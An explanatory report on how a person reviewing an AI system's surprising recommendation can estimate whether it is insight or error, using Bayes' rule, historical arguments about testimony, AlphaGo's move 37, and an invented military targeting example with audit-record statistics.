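# Judging whether a surprising AI output is insight or error before overriding it

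## The decision, and the probability rule it rests on

An AI system will sometimes give advice that the person receiving it thinks is wrong. The system may have detected something the person missed, or it may have made an error, and the person may be unable to tell which when they have to decide. They then need to estimate how likely the system is to be right, and to judge how likely it must be before it makes sense to act on the advice. Probability theory provides a method for the estimate. The required probability depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and is highest when a mistake would kill someone.

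The best-known case of a machine that looked wrong comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, a move that normally presses an opponent's stones down towards the edge of the board. Go players learn early to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players were so shocked they suspected the human operator had made a mistake.

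After the match, Google published an estimate that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would have played the move. Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, attributes the estimate to AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games and so contained a model of how humans play. The estimate doesn't show whether the move was good.

Opinions differ more than the legend suggests on whether the move won the game. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that it "proved to be decisive", because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee, quoted on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* project page, said that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move, and that it was surely creative. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog essay from the day after the game, granted that the move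 was a blow in human terms but argued that analytically it did not win the game, since expert commentary put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. The essay also asked who, other than AlphaGo, could check the commentators' opinions.

Stronger programs can now check them. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports the analysis of KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first, then played the same move. Before searching ahead, a more recent KataGo network assigns move 37 a probability of about a quarter. The evaluation of the position barely changes over that move and the next two or three, and other moves are rated about equally good. So the move was sound and probably among the best on the board, but hardly decisive.

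Calling a move "brilliant" is itself a judgement that needs evidence, and it mixes at least two things, the move's strength and how hard it is to find. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found that the tree of possible continuations helps to predict which moves users of the website Lichess will find brilliant, even after accounting for the moves' strength. Moves that a weak engine and a strong engine both rate highly are predicted to seem less brilliant. People apparently admire a move partly because a weaker player would have missed it. Lee's own celebrated move, number 78 in the fourth game, shows that a much-admired move can be unsound. Google gave it the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it turned a losing game into Lee's only win because AlphaGo answered it badly. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, analysis with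 modern engines shows that the move should not have worked and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it.

That bad answer, at move 79, was clearly an error, made by the same program that had played move 37 three days earlier. It may have made another in the fifth game. In Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the commentator Michael Redmond says move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Google allows in its summary that an odd early move might have been a creative new one. Hassabis later spoke of a bad mistake early in the fifth game, which AlphaGo still won. A spectator who had concluded from game two that AlphaGo's strange moves are deep would have had no good way to tell whether move 48 was a mistake. Dharna and colleagues, whose 26 accounts include both discoveries and failures, argue that the same optimisation process produces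 both.

### What the reviewer has to decide

In this report, the reviewer is the person who can accept or override the AI system's output. Overriding means doing anything other than what the system recommends, including doing nothing. An output is surprising if it contradicts the judgement the reviewer would have made without it. A surprising output is an insight if it is correct and an error if it is incorrect.

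On this definition, whether an output is surprising depends on who is reviewing it. Move 37 astonished Go professionals in 2016 and would astonish fewer of them today. The reviewer therefore needs to form his own judgement before he sees the AI's recommendation, because afterwards he can't tell whether he would have disagreed with it.

"Correct" has to be defined independently of the final result. In Go, a move is correct if no better one was available. Move 37 meets that standard or comes very close, so it counts as an insight even though it had little effect on the result. Move 78 probably doesn't meet it, although it won the game. People who judge a recommendation only by its outcome will credit or blame the system for luck.

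Kahn compares move 37 with the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max 8 aircraft, in which an automated system acted on faulty sensor data and the pilots had no easy way to see that it was doing so. He asks how a company board can tell one kind of surprise from the other. His question combines two that are better kept separate. The first is how probable it is that the output is correct, which evidence about the system and the situation can help answer. The second is how probable that must be before one acts on the output, which depends on the consequences of being wrong.

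That required level is called the action threshold. It is the lowest probability of being correct at which acting on the output has a lower expected loss than not acting. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by the probability of incurring it. Suppose a surprising output has a 70 per cent chance of being correct. A Go player with no better idea should play the move, because the worst result is a lost game. If the output would push a plane's nose down near the ground, the pilot should not accept a 30 per cent chance that the flight computer is wrong. Following the computer could cause a crash, which makes it an irreversible act, meaning one whose harm nobody can undo if it proves mistaken.

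Two reviewers can therefore agree about the probability and still be right to act differently. A reviewer may also properly refuse a recommendation he believes is correct if his confidence falls below the threshold, and he should be able to say exactly that. An officer who dreads a wrongful strike may be tempted to report that the system is probably wrong when he means that "probably right" is not good enough here. Someone can later check a report that the system is probably wrong against the system's results, but the check is worthless if the officer used the report to express caution.

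### Bayes' rule in odds form

For the first question the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before one takes a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, i.e. the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75 per cent makes odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule reads:

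posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the output is correct than if it is incorrect. The probability that the output is correct and the evidence appears is the prior probability that the output is correct times the probability of the evidence if it is correct. The probability that the output is incorrect and the evidence appears is calculated the same way. Once the evidence has appeared, these are the only two possibilities left, so the ratio of their probabilities is the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

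An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose a Go program has played 100 moves that contradicted a professional's judgement, and later analysis found 40 of them correct and 60 incorrect. For the next such move, the prior probability of being correct is 40 per cent, and the prior odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The professional consults a second program, which endorses the move. The second program has endorsed 90 per cent of correct surprising moves and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, so the posterior probability is 2/(2+1), or about 67 per cent.

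The same case in counts:

| | Second program endorses | Second program rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Move incorrect | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The second program endorses 54 moves, of which 36 are correct, so the probability that the move is correct is again two-thirds. If the program had rejected the move, the probability would be about 9 per cent, because 4 of the 46 moves it rejects are correct.

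The counts show the share of endorsed moves that are correct, which is what the professional needs and which depends just as much on how often the second program endorses incorrect moves. People often confuse it with the 90 per cent, which is the share of correct moves that are endorsed. Suppose the two programs share much of their training and so tend to make the same mistakes, and the second endorses 60 per cent of the incorrect moves instead of 30. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.5. The second program endorses 36 correct moves and 36 incorrect ones, so an endorsed move has only an even chance of being correct.

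A milder version of this doubt applies to KataGo's evaluation of move 37. According to Go Magic, DeepMind published its methods and other developers reproduced them, so KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated source would be. Nobody can tell how much weaker from a single move.

Many systems attach a probability to each output. A reviewer can use that figure instead of doing the arithmetic only if somebody has checked that the system is calibrated. A system is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 70 per cent turn out to be true, and likewise for every other figure it gives. The check must cover surprising outputs in particular, because a system can be well calibrated over all its cases and badly overconfident in the few where a competent person disagrees.

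### The running example

This example and the numbers used later are invented. An officer reviews the output of a targeting-support system, software that combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and records of past movements to recommend targets. He has been watching a vehicle on the video and thinks it is civilian. The system then classifies it as carrying enemy fighters and recommends a strike. The officer can approve the strike or override the recommendation by holding fire.

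He is the reviewer, and the output is surprising, since without it he would have left the vehicle alone. It is correct if the vehicle is the military target that the system reports, and incorrect if the vehicle is civilian. (Real cases have awkward middle states, such as a fighter driving his family, and the example leaves them out.)

Either explanation fits what the officer can see. The system may have matched a radio signal to the vehicle, which he could not have seen in the video. Or it may have reacted to a make and colour of vehicle that was common among the hostile examples in its training data. The officer's own judgment that the vehicle was civilian doesn't settle the question either, because he based it on an aerial picture.

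Bayes' rule tells him how to combine evidence, but it does not supply the evidence, and three quantities are still missing.

- **The record of surprises.** This is the share of the system's past surprising outputs that proved correct. It is distinct from the system's overall accuracy, which includes all the easy cases where officer and system agreed, and it gives him his starting odds.
- **The chance that this input lies inside the validated envelope.** The validated envelope is the range of inputs and conditions in which somebody has tested the system's performance and found it adequate. A record built up on open desert roads may be a poor guide to a vehicle in a crowded village.
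- **The costs of each mistake.** If the officer strikes and the system was wrong, he has killed civilians. If he holds fire and it was right, armed fighters drive on and may kill others, though he may also get a second look at them. The ratio between these two costs sets his action threshold.

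## How far surprise by itself counts against an output

Before he looks up any of these quantities, the officer already knows that the output struck him as improbable. That should count heavily against the output in some cases and not at all in others, depending on how the system makes its mistakes. Much of the theory comes from an eighteenth-century argument about whether anyone should believe a witness who reports a miracle.

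### Testimony to improbable events

David Hume argued in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748) that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". He treated a miracle as the extreme case of an improbable event, so the maxim applies to lesser surprises too. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, turns the maxim into a formula. Let m be the probability of the event before anyone reports it, and let f be the probability that testimony of this kind is false, whatever it is about. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f), and a false report has probability (1 − m)f. The true report is more probable exactly when f is less than m. On this reading, one should believe a report only if reports of its kind are false less often than such events happen.

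The maxim works well for a medical test. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. The test errs a thousand times more often than the condition occurs, so someone who tests positive has only about 1 chance in 1,002 of having it. Most people guess far higher. Millican credits Hume with anticipating what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later identified as the base-rate fallacy, the habit of considering how reliable evidence is and forgetting how rare the reported thing is. *Truth-Ratios, Evidential Fit, and Deferring to Informants with Low Error Probabilities* (Roche and Roche, 2024) studies the same temptation to defer to a test, an expert or a device because it seldom errs.

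Richard Price, who had Thomas Bayes's work on probability published after Bayes's death, replied to Hume in the 1760s that improbability as such does not reduce the capacity of testimony to report the truth. People believe a report of which ticket won a lottery, although the odds against that ticket were enormous. Millican adds a case from sport. In 1967 BBC radio announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up. If one such announcement in twenty contained a mistake, a mistake was more probable beforehand than a Foinavon win. Listeners who applied Hume's maxim in the form above would have wrongly rejected the news.

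Price also went too far when he claimed that, if nobody intends to deceive, testimony "communicates its own probability" to the event. On this view, a witness who is right nine times in ten makes whatever he says 90 per cent probable, but the medical test shows that this can't be true in general. Hume's maxim and Price's claim both rest on the assumption that a given kind of testimony has a fixed probability of being false, no matter what it reports. Millican, who defends Hume on most points, thinks this assumption fails. For example, someone looking over a foggy loch at twilight is more likely to mistake a log for a monster than the reverse.

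The dispute over Hume's essay continues. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman argues that almost nothing in the essay is both original and sound. He holds that an adequate theory of evidence must allow that testimony could establish even a resurrection, while giving little credence to most actual reports of such events. He argues that the probability theory of Hume's contemporaries can meet both demands.

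In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, a chapter of his 1814 *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn containing 1,000 numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces number 79. Laplace calculates that the announcement is true with probability 9/10. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces the white ball, the probability that the announcement is true is 9/1008, or less than 1 per cent. Number 79 and the white ball each had one chance in a thousand of being drawn, and the witness is equally honest in both cases. The results differ because a liar who has seen another number drawn has 999 false numbers to choose from and will rarely choose 79, while a liar who has seen a black ball drawn can only say "white".

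### The cab and the lottery

Two calculations show the difference. The first is a version of a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous. In a city, 15 per cent of the cabs are green and the rest are blue. A cab hits someone at night, and a witness says it was green. In tests, he identified either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time.

If the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs under these conditions, 15 would be green, and he would call 12 of them green. The other 85 would be blue, and he would call 17 of those green by mistake. Of his 29 reports of "green", 12 would be correct, so the probability that his report is correct is 12/29, or about 41 per cent, even though he identifies 80 per cent of all cabs correctly. In odds form, the prior odds are 15 to 85, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the posterior odds are 12 to 17.

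Suppose a fair lottery has n tickets, and a witness to the draw names the winning ticket correctly with probability p. When he is wrong, he is equally likely to name any of the other n − 1 tickets. He says that ticket 79 won.

- The probability that ticket 79 won and he says so is 1/n × p, which is p/n.
- The probability that another ticket won and he says 79 is (n − 1)/n × (1 − p) × 1/(n − 1), which comes to (1 − p)/n.

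The probability that his report is correct is the true reports divided by all the reports:

(p/n) / (p/n + (1 − p)/n) = p

If the witness is right 80 per cent of the time, his report is 80 per cent likely to be correct, whether the lottery has ten tickets or ten million. He deserves about twice the confidence of the cab witness, though he reports a far less probable event. In odds form, with 1,000 tickets, the prior odds are only 1 to 999, but the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2/999, or 3,996. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio is so high because a mistaken witness would very rarely have said "79".

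So the reviewer has to consider both how improbable a claim is and how often the source's errors take the form of that particular claim. In the cab problem, blue cabs are so common that false reports of green outnumber true ones. In the lottery, each ticket gets only a tiny share of the errors, in proportion to its chance of winning. The Foinavon announcement is believable for the same reason, since a careless announcer could have made countless other mistakes and would hardly ever have made that one.

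### Which errors an AI system makes

An AI system's errors can follow either pattern. Consider an image classifier with 1,000 labels, all equally common, that labels nine images in ten correctly. If its errors scatter evenly, any label it assigns is 90 per cent likely to be correct, as in the lottery. Now suppose a fault sends one error in nine to the label "tank". Out of 10,000 images, 10 show tanks, and the classifier labels 9 of these correctly. It mislabels 999 of the other 9,990 images, 111 of them as tanks. Only 9 of its 120 "tank" labels are therefore correct, or 7.5 per cent, although its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. Laplace made the same calculation for a witness who had staked money on number 79 and so tended to name it when he lied.

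Anyone who knows roughly how common tanks are can detect this fault without checking any images, because the classifier reports twelve times too many tanks. The US Patriot air-defence system seems to have had this type of fault in 2003, when it classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

The officer's targeting-support system is closer to the cab witness. If it can only label a vehicle military or civilian, every error about a civilian vehicle is a "military" label. Where most vehicles are civilian, such errors can easily outnumber the correct detections, so the officer's surprise properly counts against a "military" output. But suppose the system identified this vehicle, out of 3,000 in the district, as a particular commander's car. The low prior probability would not in itself be a reason for doubt, provided that the system's errors were spread evenly over all 3,000. However, most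 of the errors may fall on vehicles of one make and colour, and if this is one of those, the output is as suspect as the classifier's tanks.

A specific answer becomes much more credible when it passes a check that a wrong answer would probably fail. In a hypothetical case, a maintenance system flags one of an engine's 10,000 parts as cracked, and the engineer gives it a 10 per cent chance of being right. She removes the part and finds a discoloration that every cracked part has but only one sound part in 1,000 has. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the odds that the part is cracked rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which is a probability above 99 per cent.

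The check is evidence that the system was right only if the system did not use the discoloration to make its choice. If it had searched camera images for discoloured parts, its false alarms would pass the check as easily as its correct findings, so the check would not help the engineer tell them apart.

### What a surprising report does to trust in its source

All these calculations assume that the source's accuracy is known. Reviewers often don't know it, and then a surprising report is evidence about both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains and tests a simple model of this, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports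 at random, as if tossing a coin. The recipient starts with a probability that the claim is true and a probability that the source is reliable, and uses Bayes' rule to revise both.

Bovens and Hartmann's own example, according to Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, starts with a 30 per cent chance that the claim is true and a 50 per cent chance that the source is reliable. In 1,000 such cases:

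| | Cases | Source says the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 150 | 150 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 350 | 0 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | 150 | 75 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 350 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

The source asserts the claim in 400 cases. The claim is true in 225 of them, so the report raises the claim's probability from 30 to about 56 per cent. The source is reliable in 150 of them, so the same report lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

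Many people find that combination odd. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, described a "reverse method" in which a fantastic story leads us to reconsider our trust in the teller instead of accepting the story. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (2012), objects that doubt about the teller doesn't stop the story from becoming more probable. Before the report, the most likely state of affairs is usually that nothing strange happened and the witness is honest. The report nearly rules that out, so the event and the witness's unreliability both become more probable. In the table, the 350 cases with a false claim and a reliable source are the ones ruled out.

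In the same model, a reliable source asserts the claim as often as it is true, which is 30 per cent of the time, and an unreliable source asserts it 50 per cent of the time. The report is therefore somewhat more typical of an unreliable source, so trust should fall. In general, trust should fall if the claim is less probable than the chance that an unreliable source would make it. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, a reliable source names ticket 79 once in 1,000 draws, and so does a source that picks tickets at random. Trust should then stay the same, because the report is equally likely from either source.

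McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, reaches the same conclusion about lotteries. A witness's credibility doesn't fall if the outcome he reports was improbable only because it was specific. McGrew adds that even when credibility does fall, the testimony can still substantially confirm what it reports, and that agreement from an independent witness can restore some of the lost credibility.

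A related model by Erik Olsson and a colleague, which Collins and colleagues also describe, allows for a source that is wrong more often than a coin toss would be, so its reports are evidence that the opposite is true. One example would be a classifier whose two labels someone has swapped.

A long run of surprises calls for more suspicion than a single one. Fogelin's main example is Henry, who claims to have met one celebrity after another in unlikely places. McGrew assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to each meeting, and the same to Henry being an extravagant liar. After his first story, the meeting and the lying are each just over 50 per cent likely. After a second story about a different celebrity, he is about 99 per cent likely to be a liar, and each meeting is only about 2 per cent likely. The probabilities diverge because lying would explain both stories, whereas each meeting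 would explain only one.

An AI system that produces several unrelated surprising outputs in one afternoon is in Henry's position, because a single broken sensor could explain them all. The argument for error is weaker when a single advantage could explain them just as well. For example, AlphaGo's opponents could explain its strange moves by the fact that it was the stronger player.

### When independent sources agree

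If more sources make the same improbable claim, and each has its own 50 per cent chance of being reliable, the first source regains credibility. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, a source has a 75 per cent chance of making the claim if the claim is true and a 25 per cent chance if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Reports so far | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the first source is reliable |
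|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 79% | 53% |
| 3 | 92% | 61% |

After the second report, the first source is already slightly more credible than it was at the start. This depends on the sources being independent, meaning that one source's mistake doesn't make another source more likely to make the same mistake.

When several independent witnesses agree, an initially less plausible report can earn more confidence than an initially more plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003). In an example from Laplace, two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both announce that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability rises to 2079/2080, even though number 2 was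 far less likely to be drawn. This is because two lying witnesses must agree when there is only one wrong number to name, but would agree only about once in 99 times when there are 99.

The effect disappears when the liars can tell only one lie. In the urn with 999 black balls and one white one, two independent witnesses who report white, each right nine times in ten, raise the probability of the white ball only to 7.5 per cent. Three raise it to about 42 per cent, and it takes a fourth to make the white ball more likely than not. For any number of witnesses, a rarer ball would mean less confidence in their report.

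Philosophers have argued about how general the effect is. Olsson objected to the claim, which he attributed to L. Jonathan Cohen, that when two witnesses agree, the less probable their information is, the more confident we may be that it is true. Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002), in *Too odd (not) to be true?*, doubted that Cohen had meant anything so strong, and pointed out that the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense. They also thought the claim contained much more truth than Olsson allowed. In his reply, *Corroborating Testimony and Ignorance* (2002), Olsson welcomed their improvements to his model but thought their defence of Cohen had failed.

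Olsson's version of the claim, which may not be what Cohen meant, can be tested with a simple model. Two witnesses look at a police line-up in which each suspect is equally likely to be guilty. Each witness has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks a suspect at random. If both pick the same man, the probability that he is guilty is 90 per cent with two suspects, 89 per cent with three, 90 per cent with five, 93 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. So the claim is false as a universal rule, but it holds in this model from three suspects upwards. The large numbers matter most for a reviewer. If two unrelated systems each pick the same item out of thousands, the item's improbability makes their agreement stronger evidence that they are right. Two systems that both say "military" when the only other option is "civilian" could easily have agreed by accident.

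People seem to revise their trust roughly as these models recommend. Collins and colleagues gave participants expected and unexpected claims from better and worse sources, for instance a nurse or a drug addict recommending valium for a severe cough. Participants adjusted their trust in the source based on how expected the claim was, and weighed the claim based on who made it.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether trust recovers. They told 100 people that the historical chance of a UK stock-market crash within six months was 5 per cent, then asked how likely one was now. The average answer was 32 per cent, close to the figure in Bovens and Hartmann's example, and participants rated the reliability of economists at 60 out of 100. Three economists then declared in turn that they were completely certain of a crash. After the first report, participants thought a crash was more likely and that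 economist was less reliable. When the others agreed, trust in the first economist rose again, although that economist had said nothing more. The data were about 10,900 times more probable if the first report had changed people's trust than if it had not, and about 350 times more probable in a second experiment with another 100 people. Trust fell again when participants learned that all three economists had trained at the same school.

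These results show the direction in which people revise their trust, but not whether they revise it by the right amount. The participants in the crash experiment never found out whether the market crashed, so they could compare the first economist only with their own opinion. A reviewer in that position will trust an AI system a little less each time it contradicts him, even when it is right and he is wrong. If his own judgement is poor, he may learn to distrust a good system.

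Verified outcomes can correct this, which is why the officer needs the record of surprises. Once he has it, he should not mark the output down again merely because it surprised him. Every case in the record also contradicted a reviewer's judgement, so a further deduction would count the surprise twice. He has grounds for one only if this output is much stranger than those in the record, or if it carries a label on which the system's errors are known to be concentrated.

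## Estimating how often the system's past surprises were right

The supplier will probably quote the officer the system's overall accuracy, say 95 per cent, but he needs to know how often the system is right when he disagrees with it. For a yes/no question, a short calculation gives a first estimate.

Suppose the system answers correctly with probability a and the reviewer with probability h, and an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. They can disagree in two ways:

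- The system is right and the reviewer is wrong, with probability a(1 − h).
- The system is wrong and the reviewer is right, with probability (1 − a)h.

There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The probability that it is the system is therefore

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

If a is 0.95 and h is 0.85, this comes to 0.1425/0.185, or 0.77. If a and h are equal, it is 0.5, whatever their value.

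| System's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Share of cases in which they disagree | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 32% | 89% |
| 95% | 85% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 5.9% | 16% |

So an expert should be suspicious of the same system that a novice should defer to. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) brings together ten datasets in which people and AI systems judged the same cases. Two of them show how much the person's accuracy matters. In sorting book reviews into positive and negative, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and people 88 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people only 51 per cent. The two AI systems were about equally accurate, but the formula gives the first a 42 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement and the second an 87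 per cent chance.

Even 77 per cent may be far too high for the officer, because it averages over disagreements in both directions. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 vehicles in an area are military, and that the system is 95 per cent accurate and the reviewer 85 per cent accurate on both military and civilian vehicles.

| Disagreement | System right | System wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
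| System "military", reviewer "civilian" | 285 | 765 | 27% |
| System "civilian", reviewer "military" | 2,565 | 85 | 97% |
| All disagreements | 2,850 | 850 | 77% |

This is the cab problem again, with civilian vehicles in place of the blue cabs. An officer deciding whether to strike should count only past surprises that went in the same direction as the current one.

### What shared errors change

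Errors are seldom independent. A vehicle under trees is hard for both the officer and the system, and they may both get it wrong. Let b be the probability that both are wrong. The system alone is then right with probability 1 − h − b, the reviewer alone with probability 1 − a − b, and the system's share of the disagreements becomes

(1 − h − b) / (2 − a − h − 2b)

With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85, independence makes b, the probability that both are wrong, equal to 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075. If b is actually 0.03, they disagree in 14 per cent of cases instead of 18.5, and the system is right in 86 per cent of those disagreements instead of 77. Shared errors raise the proportion of disagreements in which the more accurate of the two is right, because they make up a larger share of its mistakes. They also make agreement less reliable. When the two agree, they are wrong 3.5 per cent of the time,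 compared with less than 1 per cent under independence.

Berger and colleagues' averages over all ten datasets fit this pattern. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. In 21 per cent of all cases it disagreed with the person and was right, and in 13 per cent it disagreed and was wrong, so it was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. These figures imply that people alone were right about 69 per cent of the time and that both were wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If the AI's and people's errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 7 per cent of cases, and the AI would have been right in about 60 per cent of disagreements. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and because pooling hard tasks with easy ones by itself creates some overlap in errors.

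The formula is useful before anyone has a record of surprises, mainly as a warning against relying on the overall accuracy figure. It requires a, h and b for the cases at hand, and a reviewer who could measure all three could count the surprises directly instead.

### Keeping the record

The reviewer has to write down the judgement he forms before seeing the output, because memory is unreliable. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that experts who estimate from memory will overrate their own unaided accuracy. After learning of an AI error, they may also wrongly believe that they would never have made it.

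The record needs to include every surprise, even those that led to nothing. Lehner and Yeo of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, use invented figures to show what happens when it includes only the cases that someone notices. In their example, clinicians read the scans of 100,000 patients with an AI system, which changes the diagnosis for the better in 11,500 cases and for the worse in 8,000. A cancer missed because of the AI usually leads to an inquiry, so the hospital discovers 80 per cent of these. It discovers 10 per cent of the false alarms that the AI caused, and only 1 per cent of the cases in which the AI helped, because few people investigate a correct diagnosis. The hospital would then know of 1,500 changes for the worse and 115 for the better. From this record, it would conclude that the AI was right in 7 per cent of the cases where it changed the diagnosis,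 when the true figure is 59 per cent.

The auditor also has to establish the truth independently of the system's output and the reviewer's opinion. For the officer's unit, this could be done by a patrol that stops the vehicle, or by a later, closer view of the people who get out of it. A second opinion on the same picture is much weaker evidence. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person who judged the case alone agreed with the AI 53 per cent of the time.

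Other AI systems may miss the same errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an early draft of a proof that Liu co-authored. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems found no error in it, but OSVerify, a checking tool he helped develop, then found one. The twelve clean checks were not independent pieces of evidence.

An imperfect check also distorts the record predictably. In one test on solutions to research-level problems, OSVerify, running on a deliberately weak model, caught 62 per cent of the invalid solutions and rejected at most 5 per cent of the valid ones. If an auditor used a similar tool to check 100 surprises, 50 of them correct, it would pass about 47 of the correct ones and 19 of the incorrect ones. The auditor would then record 66 surprises as correct instead of 50, but could adjust the count if the tool's error rates were known.

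### What forty cases can show

The officer's unit has recorded 40 audited surprises inside the validated envelope in which, as now, the system reported a military vehicle and the reviewer saw a civilian one. The system was right in 32 of them, so the record of surprises is 0.80. If the present vehicle is also inside the envelope, the officer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the system is right.

With only 40 cases, the observed rate could differ considerably from the true rate by chance. If the system's true rate is p, the share of correct outputs in 40 cases will usually fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/40). The values of p for which 0.80 falls within that range run from 0.65 to 0.90, which is a 95 per cent confidence interval. The corresponding odds that an output is correct range from less than 2 to 1 to almost 9 to 1. If the unit had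 audited 400 cases and found 320 correct, the interval would run from 0.76 to 0.84, about a third as wide for ten times the work.

For a single decision the officer needs one probability, and Laplace's rule of succession supplies it. If s of n past cases were successes, the probability that the next one will be a success is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the officer it gives 33/42, or 0.79, which is close enough to 0.80 that the example can keep the simpler figure. The rule matters more when the record is short. A system that was right in all of its first five surprises gets 6/7, or 86 per cent, instead of an implausible 100 per cent. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if we assume that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first case. With no record at all it gives 50 per cent, which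 is too generous if there is reason to think that the system's surprises are mostly errors.

He can still use the interval to tell whether more auditing could change his decision. It could if his action threshold lies between 0.65 and 0.90. If the threshold is 0.99, every value in the interval is well below it, so he doesn't need to keep debating the record.

When someone claims that a system almost never errs, the rule of three can be used to estimate how high its error rate might still be. If the system's surprises have been right in all n cases, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate is below about 3/n. The rule follows from the fact that a system with true error rate e has probability (1 − e)ⁿ of being right in all n cases. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

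Claiming an error rate under 5 per cent requires 60 cases without an error. Claiming a rate under 1 per cent requires 300, and under one in a thousand requires 3,000. A single error raises the requirement for the 5 per cent claim to about 95 cases. These requirements rest on an upper bound, which is much more cautious than a best estimate. After 60 cases without an error, the chance of an error next time is only 1/62, or 1.6 per cent, by the rule of succession.

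Samples this large are hard to collect. A unit that audits one surprise a week needs almost fourteen months to reach 60 cases, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. The formula also requires independent cases. If 15 of the officer's 40 surprises came from one convoy on one afternoon, the system may have been right or wrong about all 15 for the same reason, and the interval should be wider than the one the formula gives.

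### What corrupts a record

The arithmetic is valid only if the audited cases are a fair sample of all surprises. They often aren't, because many organisations find out whether an output was right only if somebody acted on it.

Suppose the system produced 100 surprising outputs, and the officer's record includes only the 40 that officers followed. Officers tend to follow the more convincing ones. Perhaps 32 of those 40 were correct, but only 18 of the other 60. The audited record would then show that 80 per cent of surprising outputs were correct, when the true figure was 50 per cent. Without information about the other 60, a reader of the record could conclude only that between 32 and 92 of the 100 were correct.

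An officer who starts from the 80 per cent in that record and then adds his own reasons for believing the output also counts those reasons twice, because similar reasons decided which cases entered the record. The remedy is to audit a random sample of the rejected outputs. If the unit had checked 20 of the 60 rejected outputs and found 6 correct, it could have estimated that 18 of the 60 were correct and reached the right overall rate of 50 per cent.

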